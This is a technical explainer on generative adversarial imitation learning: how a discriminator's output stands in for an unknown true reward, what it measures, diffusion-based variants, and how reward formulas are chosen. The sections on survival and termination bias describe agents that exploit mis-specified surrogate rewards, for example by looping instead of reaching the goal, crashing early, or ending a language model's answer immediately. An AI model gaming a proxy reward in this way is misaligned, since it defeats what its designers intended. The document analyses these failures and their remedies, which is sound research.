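# Learning a substitute reward from demonstrations: how a discriminator can stand in for an unknown true reward

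## The unknown reward and the claim about a learned substitute

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it, without receiving a score. Researchers use it for tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify, such as highway driving. Recordings of highway driving are plentiful. The public NGSIM (Next-Generation Simulation) datasets, for example, contain 45 minutes of traffic on each of two Californian highways, sampled ten times a second. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) used them to train simulated drivers. The recordings do not include what the human drivers were trying to achieve.

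Drivers can't easily supply the reward either. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. Someone has to put a number on each item before a computer can maximise the result, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could do this with any confidence, even though they could both drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2024), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight sanity checks to hand-written reward functions from published work on self-driving and found near-universal flaws.

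The formal description of the problem cuts driving into time steps. At each step the car is in a state *s* (its speed, its place in the lane, the distances to other cars) and the driver takes an action *a* (an acceleration and a turn rate, say). A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A reward r(s, a) is a number for each state-action pair, high for good driving and low for bad. What the driver maximises is the discounted return, the sum of rewards over the trip with later ones counting for less:

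$$R(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the expectation averages over the ways a trip under π can turn out. Reinforcement learning methods search for a policy with a high return by trial. They run the policy, find which actions led to more reward, and make those actions more likely. All of them require *r*. In this literature, the "true reward" is the unknown *r* that the expert is assumed to be maximising. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise it, without necessarily succeeding.

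### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning does not need a reward. It treats each recorded state as an input and the driver's action in that state as the target output, then fits a policy to these pairs by supervised learning.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the weakness of this approach back to Dean Pomerleau's work of 1988. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual reasons why no clone is perfect: the network may be too small, the recordings cover only part of the task, sensors are noisy, and the demonstrators themselves overshoot and hesitate. So at some point the clone steers slightly wrong and the car edges towards the side of the road. Human drivers are rarely there, so the training data contain few examples of what to do next, and the clone's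 next prediction is worse.

Suppose a clone errs on one step in a thousand while it stays in familiar states, and never recovers after its first error. Over 100 steps, which is ten seconds at NGSIM's rate, it makes about five bad steps on average, compared with 0.1 for a hundred independent predictions. Over 200 steps it makes about twenty, so doubling the length of the trip roughly quadruples the number of bad steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved more generally that the bound on a policy's shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps, because the policy influences the states it will later face.

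The square depends on how one trains the clone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the log of the probability the clone gave to the expert's action. With that loss, the number of demonstrations the clone needs does not have to grow with the length of the task if the total reward stays in a fixed range and the set of candidate policies contains the expert's and is not too rich. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen as the task got longer.

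Steering may be a worse case, because steering commands are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a clone's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well will destabilise one of the two systems. In their simulation of such a system, applying no control ended up better than every learned policy.

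The two results are compatible. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues requires the clone to match the expert's action probabilities more closely than is feasible for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. The exponential result is a worst case on a purpose-built example. The walking robot also has continuous actions but showed no such growth, so compounding error is best seen as a risk whose size depends on the system. Simchowitz and colleagues list ways to avoid exponential growth, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out.

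The exponential result covers methods that learn from recordings alone. Simchowitz and colleagues explicitly include methods that infer a reward from those recordings but never try anything out in the environment. Having a reward is therefore not enough to avoid the result, because the learner also has to practise in the environment.

One way to practise is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the clone drives and an expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches. This works well when an expert is available, but nobody can consult the drivers in the NGSIM recordings. A learner practising without them needs another source of feedback, which must cover states that don't appear in the recordings.

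### Inferring the reward

A reward function would work, since it assigns a value to every state and action. Unlike a list of correct answers, it can rank a hard stop above a collision. Because the learner maximises the total reward over the whole trip, it can also accept a mildly bad outcome now to avoid a much worse one later. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

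The classic algorithms for recovering an unknown reward from demonstrations require a lot of computation. They propose a reward, solve a whole reinforcement learning problem to find out what behaviour it produces, adjust the reward, and start again. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) calls many of them "extremely expensive to run" for this reason.

The answer is also not unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any recording. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, crediting Russell's 1998 work, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not remove it. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what drivers value, but it might not matter to someone who wants a simulated car that drives as they do.

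### Matching what the expert visits

Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 when it does not matter. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) records such things as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something, and the weights *w* are unknown. The return of a policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's discounted total of each feature, averaged over trips. If a learner's totals lie within ε of the expert's, then

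$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

for every weight vector of length at most 1. The true weights are one such vector, whichever it is. So the learner does nearly as well as the expert on a reward that nobody has identified.

Their algorithm still guesses a reward in each round. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies so far by the widest margin, runs reinforcement learning with the reward they define, and adds the resulting policy to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε.

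Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator, on five styles that one of them demonstrated for two minutes each. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The learned policy stayed in the middle lane the whole time, as the demonstrator did, and hit other cars about as often. Its reward weights were about −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left, which ranks left above right. Nothing in the style implies that ranking, and a demonstration that never leaves the middle lane gives no evidence of a preference between the other two. The policy therefore reproduced the demonstrated behaviour even though part of its reward was an artefact. They state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

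Many policies share the same feature totals, so matching the expert's totals does not determine which policy to choose. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered all the distributions over routes that match the expert's totals and chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference that the totals do not require. In a road network where the outcome of every turn is certain, a route's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. They fitted this model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72 per cent for a model that picks the fastest route. They also restate the guarantee that a learner matching the features performs as well as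 the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's real weights are.

Both guarantees lean on the features. If drivers care about something that is missing from φ, a learner can match every total and still drive in a way they would dislike. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme remedy, which is to give every state-action pair a feature of its own. The feature totals then become what Ho and Ermon, following earlier work, call the occupancy measure:

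$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is how often a policy is in state *s* and takes action *a*, with later visits discounted. The policy's return under any reward r(s, a) is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function of states and actions, without any assumption about features.

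Exact matching does not work in practice. Most state-action pairs never occur in a finite set of recordings, and a learner that matched the recordings exactly would have to avoid all of those pairs simply because the data is limited. A softer comparison is needed.

### The wording of the claim

Ho and Ermon introduced a substitute for the unknown reward in 2016. They asked why anyone should learn a reward if the goal is to obtain actions. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner then practises in the environment using a surrogate reward computed from the discriminator's output. Training alternates between the discriminator and the learner.

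Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function" (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). They write that a policy step that lowers this cost will move toward "expert-like regions of state-action space", "as classified by the ...". The cost is local because it applies only to the current round, and retraining the discriminator for the next round changes it. "Expert-like" means whatever this classifier has learned to associate with the expert, which could be good driving or something incidental.

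In January 2017, Kuefler and colleagues applied the method to highway driving and stated what Ho and Ermon had left implicit. They write that the surrogate "may be quite different from the true reward function optimized by experts", yet can still be used to drive the policy into regions of states and actions similar to those the expert explores. Slightly earlier, they discuss an older kind of surrogate, in which an engineer combines collisions, off-road driving, smoothness and lane position into a formula that closely approximates the true reward. If they are right, a learned surrogate does not need to resemble the true reward in this way. They do not prove the claim, but in simulation the policies they trained with a learned surrogate stayed on the road far better than cloned ones.

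A quick reader could take that sentence to mean any of three things. The visitation claim is that the trained policy visits the expert's states and takes the expert's actions in similar proportions. The performance claim is that the policy earns a high return under the true reward. The identity claim is that the surrogate is the true reward. Kuefler and colleagues assert the visitation claim and disclaim the identity claim. They don't make the performance claim there, though a reader might well infer it.

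The inference is sound if the match is exact, since equal occupancy means equal return. If the match is approximate, whether the inference holds depends on the size of the rewards. A simulated driver could match human drivers on all but a small fraction of its state-action pairs and have its crashes in that fraction. If the true reward for a crash is bad enough, this small difference in visitation produces a large difference in return. The converse is false because a policy can earn a high true return in states the expert never visits. The middle-lane driver shows that matching behaviour does not establish the identity claim. Even a correct reward would not guarantee matching behaviour, because real drivers are not optimal and several policies can tie for the best return.

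The claims also need different evidence. With human drivers, only visitation can be measured, because nobody knows the true reward. Abbeel and Ng could not report a true score for their five driving styles for the same reason. Simulated robot tasks come with a known cost function. Ho and Ermon trained their experts on it, hid it from the learner, and then used it to grade the result, which tests performance directly. Neither experiment provides much evidence about identity. Testing that requires training a new agent on the learned reward, separately from the original policy and preferably in an environment where the old behaviour no longer works.

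## How the discriminator is trained and what its output measures

GAIL computes its surrogate reward from the output of a classifier, called the discriminator, so the reward can reflect only what the discriminator learns in training. Each round of training begins with the current policy driving in a simulator. In the set-up of Kuefler and colleagues, each trip starts from a frame of the NGSIM recordings, with the policy steering one of the cars, and lasts at most 100 steps. The program stores the state and action at every step, then labels these pairs 0 and pairs from the human recordings 1. The discriminator is a neural network that takes a pair (s, a) and outputs D(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert.

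Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for a classifier with two classes:

$$L(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

An output of 0.9 on an expert pair gives a loss of −log 0.9, about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. For a learner's pair, these two losses are swapped. The total loss is the average over expert pairs plus the average over learner pairs, so the balance between the two classes does not depend on how many pairs each supplies. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every pair has a total loss of 2 log 2, about 1.39.

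The policy then takes its own step, and the next round begins with new trips. In Ho and Ermon's algorithm, the discriminator takes one gradient step per round. Only the discriminator's loss uses the expert's pairs, so the policy learns about human drivers only through D.

### The best possible output

Suppose the discriminator could take any value at any pair, independently of its values elsewhere. Write p_E for the share of the expert's pairs that are equal to (s, a), and p_π for the learner's share. These are the two occupancy measures, rescaled so that each sums to 1. The pair's contribution to the loss is

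$$-\,p_E \log D \;-\; p_\pi \log(1-D)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E / D = p_π / (1 − D), and therefore

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_\pi(s,a)}$$

The contribution curves upwards in D, so this is its minimum. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved the same result for classifiers that separate real images from generated ones. Dividing D* by 1 − D* cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves an identity that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, state for imitation learning:

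$$\log D^*(s,a) - \log\left(1-D^*(s,a)\right) = \log\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_\pi(s,a)}$$

The left side is the classifier's log-odds. The fraction on the right is the density ratio, which is the expert's frequency of the pair divided by the learner's. The log-odds are positive for pairs the expert produces more often than the learner, negative for pairs it produces less often, and zero when the frequencies are equal. Each state in the highway experiments is a list of 51 numbers, so estimating either frequency would be hard, but the classifier gives the ratio without doing so.

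We can apply the formula to a three-lane road, ignoring the actions and treating the lane as the state. The expert spends 10 per cent of the time in the left lane, 80 per cent in the centre and 10 per cent in the right, while the learner spends 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

| Lane | Expert's share | Learner's share | Best D | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.61 |
| Centre | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
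| Right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.69 |

With a thousand frames from each driver, 100 of the expert's and 500 of the learner's would be in the left lane, so a left-lane frame has a one in six chance of being the expert's. The expert uses the left and right lanes equally, but D is twice as high on the right, only because the learner overuses the left lane more than the right.

If the learner changes its driving until its shares are also 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the best D is 0.5 in every lane and all the log-odds are zero. If it overshoots to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the best D becomes 0.67 in the left and right lanes and 0.47 in the centre. The centre lane now has the lowest output, although the expert still spends 80 per cent of the time there.

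The original paper, by Ho and Ermon, uses the opposite labels, 1 for the learner's pairs and 0 for the expert's. Their D therefore equals 1 − D in the notation used here, and their policy minimises log D. Kuefler and colleagues use the labelling given above. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Lai, Wang and colleagues, mixes the two conventions. It prints Ho and Ermon's objective but describes D as the probability that a pair came from an expert, then labels expert pairs 1 in its own method. Code that combined one convention's classifier with the other's reward would train the policy away from the expert.

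### How this differs from a true reward

The best discriminator D depends only on how often the demonstrator and the learner each produce a given state-action pair, so its output does not measure whether the pair is good. By contrast, a true reward for driving might subtract a fixed amount whenever the gap to the car in front falls below five metres. That penalty is the same whoever is driving and does not change during training.

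Suppose the recorded drivers spend 4 per cent of their time at such short gaps, which is plausible for recordings like NGSIM's that range from free-flowing traffic to full congestion. While the learner spends 16 per cent of its time that close, D is 0.2 there and the surrogate discourages tailgating, as the true reward does. Once the learner has cut its share to 1 per cent, D rises to 0.8 and the surrogate favours closing the gap, which the true reward still penalises.

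The discriminator's output, D, also doesn't measure how harmful an action is. Recorded drivers almost never crash, so D is close to 0 for a crash. It is also close to 0 for any harmless habit that none of them had, such as holding the wheel unusually still. A true reward could penalize the crash thousands of times more than the habit.

This is partly desirable for imitation. If human drivers follow closely 4 per cent of the time, a realistic simulated driver should too, and a fixed penalty on short gaps would not by itself produce that share. But the discriminator's output is only a correction relative to the current learner. When the learner matches the drivers perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere, so the final discriminator may contain very little information about what drivers value.

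### Why the policy needs reinforcement learning

The "adversarial" in the method's name comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for producing images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real ones, while the generator learns to raise the discriminator's output on the images it generates. In imitation learning, the policy replaces the generator and state-action pairs replace the images.

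An image generator can learn from direct gradients. Its image varies smoothly with its weights, and D varies smoothly with the pixels, so the chain rule gives the direction in which to move each weight to raise D. A driving policy's weights determine an action, and a simulator computes the next state from that action. The chain rule generally can't be applied through the simulator, because the simulator's output can change abruptly. In the highway simulator, for instance, a following car makes an emergency stop only if the braking computed by a formula exceeds 2 m/s², and a collision ends the trip. One could still differentiate D with respect to the current action, but that gradient would omit the action's effect on later states.

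Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only the values of D along the trips that the policy has driven. It estimates the direction of improvement as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; Q(s,a)\right]$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights and Q(s, a) is the total surrogate reward from that action onwards. An action becomes more likely if expert-like driving tended to follow it. The estimate is noisy, so both Ho and Ermon and Kuefler and colleagues use trust region policy optimisation, a method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. It also takes a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon needed about as many simulated steps to imitate their experts as they had needed to train those experts on the true cost.

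The contrast between images and driving has exceptions on both sides. *RAIL* (2021), a framework for classifying adversarial imitation methods, lists ValueDICE as a method that trains the policy by backpropagating directly into the discriminator. *AdvDMD* (2026) trains an image generator by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the reward. The generator builds its image in several steps, and each step gets its own reward.

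### Finite recordings and real networks

The formula for D* assumes that the true frequencies are available and that D can take any value at any pair, but neither assumption holds in practice.

In a small sample, the observed frequencies can differ greatly from the true ones. If 20 independent frames are drawn from the three-lane expert, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of them is from the left lane. The best D for that lane is then 0, and its log-odds are minus infinity. Successive frames of a real drive are far from independent, which makes a sample more likely to miss a lane.

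The problem is worse with continuous measurements, because practically no pair occurs twice. Every recorded pair then has a frequency of zero in the learner's data, and every simulated pair has a frequency of zero in the expert's, so the loss is lowest when D is 1 on all the recorded pairs and 0 on all the simulated ones, even if the learner drives exactly like the expert. A fairly small network can come close to this minimum. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) constructs a network with a single hidden layer and one hidden unit per sample that can separate any finite set of real samples from any finite set of generated ones by, in effect, memorizing them. For a thousand pairs on each side, with 51 state features and two actions, this network has about 108,000 weights. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training a discriminator to completion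 on finite data would overfit, and they alternated single training steps of the two networks instead.

Real networks also cannot set D independently at every pair. The standard derivation assumes they can, as an exercise in Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out. Suppose a discriminator can detect only whether the car is in the centre lane. It must then give the left and right lanes the same output, and the best choice is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or 0.22, instead of 0.17 for left and 0.33 for right. The learner gets no signal that it overuses the left lane more than the right. The problem is worse when the network relies on a feature unrelated to driving well.

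Some sharing between pairs is necessary, however, because without it D could not give a sensible value to a pair that is absent from the recordings but close to one of them. The loss does not constrain D where neither the expert nor the learner has been, so D's value there depends on how the network extrapolates. A policy that has just changed may visit those states.

### Diffusion models as discriminators

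Several recent methods keep the cross-entropy loss and replace the ordinary network inside the discriminator with a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise by taking data points with a known amount of random noise added and predicting that noise. Its prediction error tends to be small for points that resemble the training data and large for others, so it can serve as a measure of resemblance.

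Wang and colleagues set D = exp(−error) and average the resulting reward over ten noise levels. D is 1 when the error is zero and approaches 0 as the error grows. The formula above still gives the ideal value of D, so D should be 0.5 once the learner matches the expert. This requires an error of log 2, about 0.69, on the expert's own data. The network therefore has to become worse at removing noise from expert data as the imitation improves.

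The design of Lai and colleagues does not have this problem. Their network takes an extra input, "expert" or "agent", and so produces two errors for each pair:

$$D(s,a) = \sigma\left(\text{error}_{\text{agent}} - \text{error}_{\text{expert}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The log-odds of this D are the difference between the two errors. A diffusion model's error is related to the log-probability of the data, so this difference is a natural stand-in for the log density ratio, and a perfect match requires only that the two errors be equal.

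Wang and colleagues trained discriminators with four recorded runs of a simulated robot and tested them on 36 other runs by the same expert, counting a pair as recognised if D was at least 0.5. Across four robots, an ordinary discriminator recognised 82 to 91 per cent of the pairs and the diffusion version 93 to 99 per cent, which they interpreted as better generalisation. But it is hard to tell from this test whether the diffusion version comes closer to the ideal output, because the test includes none of the learner's pairs. A discriminator that output 0.6 for everything would score 100 per cent. The ideal discriminator in the three-lane example would score only 80 per cent, because its output is below 0.5 for the expert's pairs in the outer lanes.

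Lai and colleagues built a toy problem with one state variable and one action, in which the expert's actions follow a broken sine wave, and plotted D over the whole state-action plane. The ordinary discriminator gave high values in a narrow band around the demonstrations and little guidance elsewhere. The diffusion version's output fell off gradually with distance from the demonstrations. The gradual decline helps a policy that has strayed, but it arguably departs from the formula, which gives a value near 0 wherever the learner goes and the expert almost never does. A smoother discriminator can therefore train a policy better without estimating the ratio more accurately.

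Wang and colleagues also compared the total surrogate reward with the total true reward on the four robots. The correlations were between 0.97 and 0.996 for the diffusion discriminator but ranged from 0.97 down to −0.89 for the ordinary one, so on one robot a higher surrogate return went with a lower true return. In *SD2AIL*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured the same diffusion method again and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. High correlations are expected when the expert was trained on the true reward, because behaving like that expert usually yields a high true reward, so they do not make the discriminator's output an evaluation of behaviour.

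Reports differ on how prone these discriminators are to overfitting. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), which adapts Lai and colleagues' discriminator to pairs of successive states, repeats their finding that it overfits less than an ordinary one. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and warn that such an expressive discriminator "can easily overfit to expert data" and give misleading rewards in unseen states. They add a term that pulls the policy towards actions the flow model generates. The two papers concern different models and tasks, and neither settles the question.

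*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, divides both errors by a temperature of 0.1, which is meant to keep D away from 0 and 1. In the formula as printed, this pushes D closer to 0 or 1. An error difference of 0.5 gives D = 0.62 without the temperature and 0.99 with it. The loss printed in both papers is also not cross-entropy. On any pair that expert and learner both produce, it falls without limit as D approaches 0 or 1, so it has no minimum at the ideal value. This is probably a slip, since both papers give the standard objective in their background sections.

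Li and colleagues also use a diffusion model to generate data, which enlarges a small set of demonstrations. They keep generated pairs whose D exceeds the average for real expert pairs, and train the discriminator on seven generated pairs for every recorded one. With a single recorded run, their method beat the earlier diffusion discriminators on most of the four robots. Because most of the expert data is generated, the discriminator's output mostly compares the learner with the diffusion model's approximation of the expert, and any error in that approximation becomes part of the learner's target.

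If a diffusion model is fitted to the expert once and then frozen, a policy rewarded for low error can find states that have low error but look nothing like the expert's. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) describes this problem and addresses it by continuing to train the model on both the expert's and the learner's data. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses no classifier. It freezes its model of the expert, fits a second model to the states the learner has visited, and computes the cost from both. The second model is refitted in every round.

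## How the discriminator's output is turned into a reward

The discriminator outputs a probability D, which a formula has to convert into a reward for reinforcement learning. Researchers use several formulas. The four below all increase with D, so within one round of training they rank state-action pairs in the same order. They differ in how steeply they rise and where they cross zero, and both differences affect the resulting policy. The last three columns show the rewards they give at the best D for each lane of the three-lane road, where the expert mostly keeps to the centre and the learner overuses the left lane.

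| Reward | Range | At D = 0.5 | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0 to ∞ | 0.69 | 0.18 | 1.30 | 0.41 |
| log D | −∞ to 0 | −0.69 | −1.79 | −0.32 | −1.10 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −∞ to ∞ | 0 | −1.61 | 0.98 | −0.69 |
| D | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

The first formula is GAIL's original reward, and Kuefler and colleagues used it too. Ho and Ermon wrote it as a cost with the opposite labels, and the source code of imitation, an open-source library of imitation learning algorithms, shows how that cost converts to −log(1 − D). The conversion is easy to miss. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) gives the expert the label 1 but lists GAIL's reward as log D, which has the opposite sign to −log(1 − D). The third formula, the log-odds, is the sum of the first two. It comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning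 (AIRL), a 2017 method by Fu, Luo and Levine. Some work on language models uses D itself as the reward.

Some discriminators output a score instead of a probability. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025), on robot locomotion, uses the reward 1 − 0.25(score − 1)², kept between 0 and 1, and adds it to a hand-written reward for the task.

### When the reward becomes infinite

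Kuefler and colleagues write that their reward "approaches infinity" as the learner's pairs become indistinguishable from the expert's "based on the predictions of" the discriminator. The reward, −log(1 − D), grows without limit only as D approaches 1, when the discriminator is sure that the pair is the expert's. If imitation succeeds and the pairs really are indistinguishable, the best discriminator can only guess, so D is 0.5 and the reward is log 2, about 0.69.

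A very high reward therefore indicates a mismatch. With the best discriminator, −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + density ratio), so a reward of 5 requires the expert to produce the pair about 147 times as often as the learner does. The learner rarely collects such a reward, because the pair is rare in its own driving. The learner's average reward cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, because the logarithm is concave and the density ratio averages at most 1 over the learner's pairs. On the three-lane road the average is 0.56, and it reaches 0.69 only when the shares match. An average well above 0.69 in training means that the discriminator is no longer the best one for the current policy.

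### Why the sign of the reward matters

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes (single runs from start to finish) have the same length, because every policy gains the same amount. In many simulators, however, the agent's behaviour can end an episode early. Rewards after the end are implicitly zero, so ending early is better for the agent if the rewards from continuing would total less than zero.

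A reward that is always positive creates survival bias, an incentive to prolong the episode, because each extra step adds to the return. Under −log(1 − D), ten steps in the left lane earn 1.8, which is more than the 1.3 for a single centre-lane step that ends the episode. The agent therefore earns more by prolonging behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the learner's than by finishing with behaviour that looks like the expert's.

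An always-negative reward has the opposite effect, called termination bias. Under log D, ten steps in the centre lane give a total reward of −3.2, while one left-lane step that ends in a crash gives −1.8, so crashing at once gives the higher total. The same thing can happen to language models. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) considers a model rewarded with the log-probability of each token (word fragment) it writes. Log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total. The paper proves that ending the answer immediately gives the highest total reward wherever the end marker is the most likely next token.

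Survival bias may partly explain why the policies in the highway experiments were good at staying on the road. Kuefler and colleagues end a trip early if the car collides, leaves the road or reverses, and their reward is always positive. If their discriminator had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every pair, a full trip of 100 steps would still have earned 69, ignoring discounting, and a trip that ended in a crash after 20 steps would have earned 14. Comparing these policies with cloned ones can't show how large the effect was, because the cloned policies were trained without any reward.

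### Experiments that exposed the bias

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested a constant reward of this kind. They fixed D at 0.5 and trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Training used no demonstrations, yet the policy reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning.

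They also gave an example in which the bias prevents imitation. An expert starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator for this learner gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. The rewards under −log(1 − D) are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44, more than the 1.78 earned by the expert's route.

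Retraining the discriminator would not stop this learner from looping. If the learner looped almost forever, the retrained discriminator would give a higher reward for the step to the goal. But looping endlessly from state 2 onwards is worth about 34, and the reward for that step, −log(1 − D), reaches 34 only when D is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

Kostrikov and colleagues found the same failure on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and the always-positive reward, the arm completely failed to learn the task.

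The direction of the bias can depend on the implementation. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states for ten steps or leave early. Each step is worth +1 in the first task, so staying is right, and −1 in the second, so leaving is right. Two of the three public GAIL implementations they ran matched the expert in the first task and did worse than a random policy in the second, and the third did the reverse.

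### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by learning a reward for what follows the end of an episode, instead of treating it as worth zero. When an episode ends, the agent moves to an artificial "absorbing" state and stays there. An extra input marks this state, and all other inputs are zero. The program adds the state to both the expert's and the learner's data, so the discriminator assigns it a reward like any other state. The agent collects this reward at every later step. At the last real step, these future rewards are worth γ/(1 − γ) times the absorbing state's reward, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, that is 99 times the reward.

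If the expert finishes faster than the learner, the absorbing state is more common in the expert's data and its reward rises, which encourages the learner to finish. If the learner crashes and the expert does not, the absorbing state's reward falls. When the two match, D is 0.5 before and after the episode ends, so the agent gains nothing by ending it earlier or later. With this change and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

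AIRL needs the same correction. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that AIRL leaves the absorbing state out of its training data and so cannot learn a reward for it.

### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, proposed the simpler remedy of using the log-odds as the reward. They call this reward neutral because it can be positive or negative.

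Their argument starts with an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R for every expert action and 0 for any other. The learner follows the expert until one step before the goal. Finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong action and an expert action earns nothing now, R one step later, R again two steps after that, and so on:

$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

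This is more than R whenever γ exceeds 0.618, and about 50R at the usual value of 0.99. At that value, the expert's trajectory is far from optimal under the discriminator's reward, so a policy that maximised this reward would not imitate the expert, even though the discriminator recognises every expert action perfectly.

If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, the loop is worth −R/(1 + γ), which is negative, so finishing the task is better for any discount factor. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worth less than completing the task.

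Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. Empty and DoorKey end only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates in per cent.

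| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Log-odds | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

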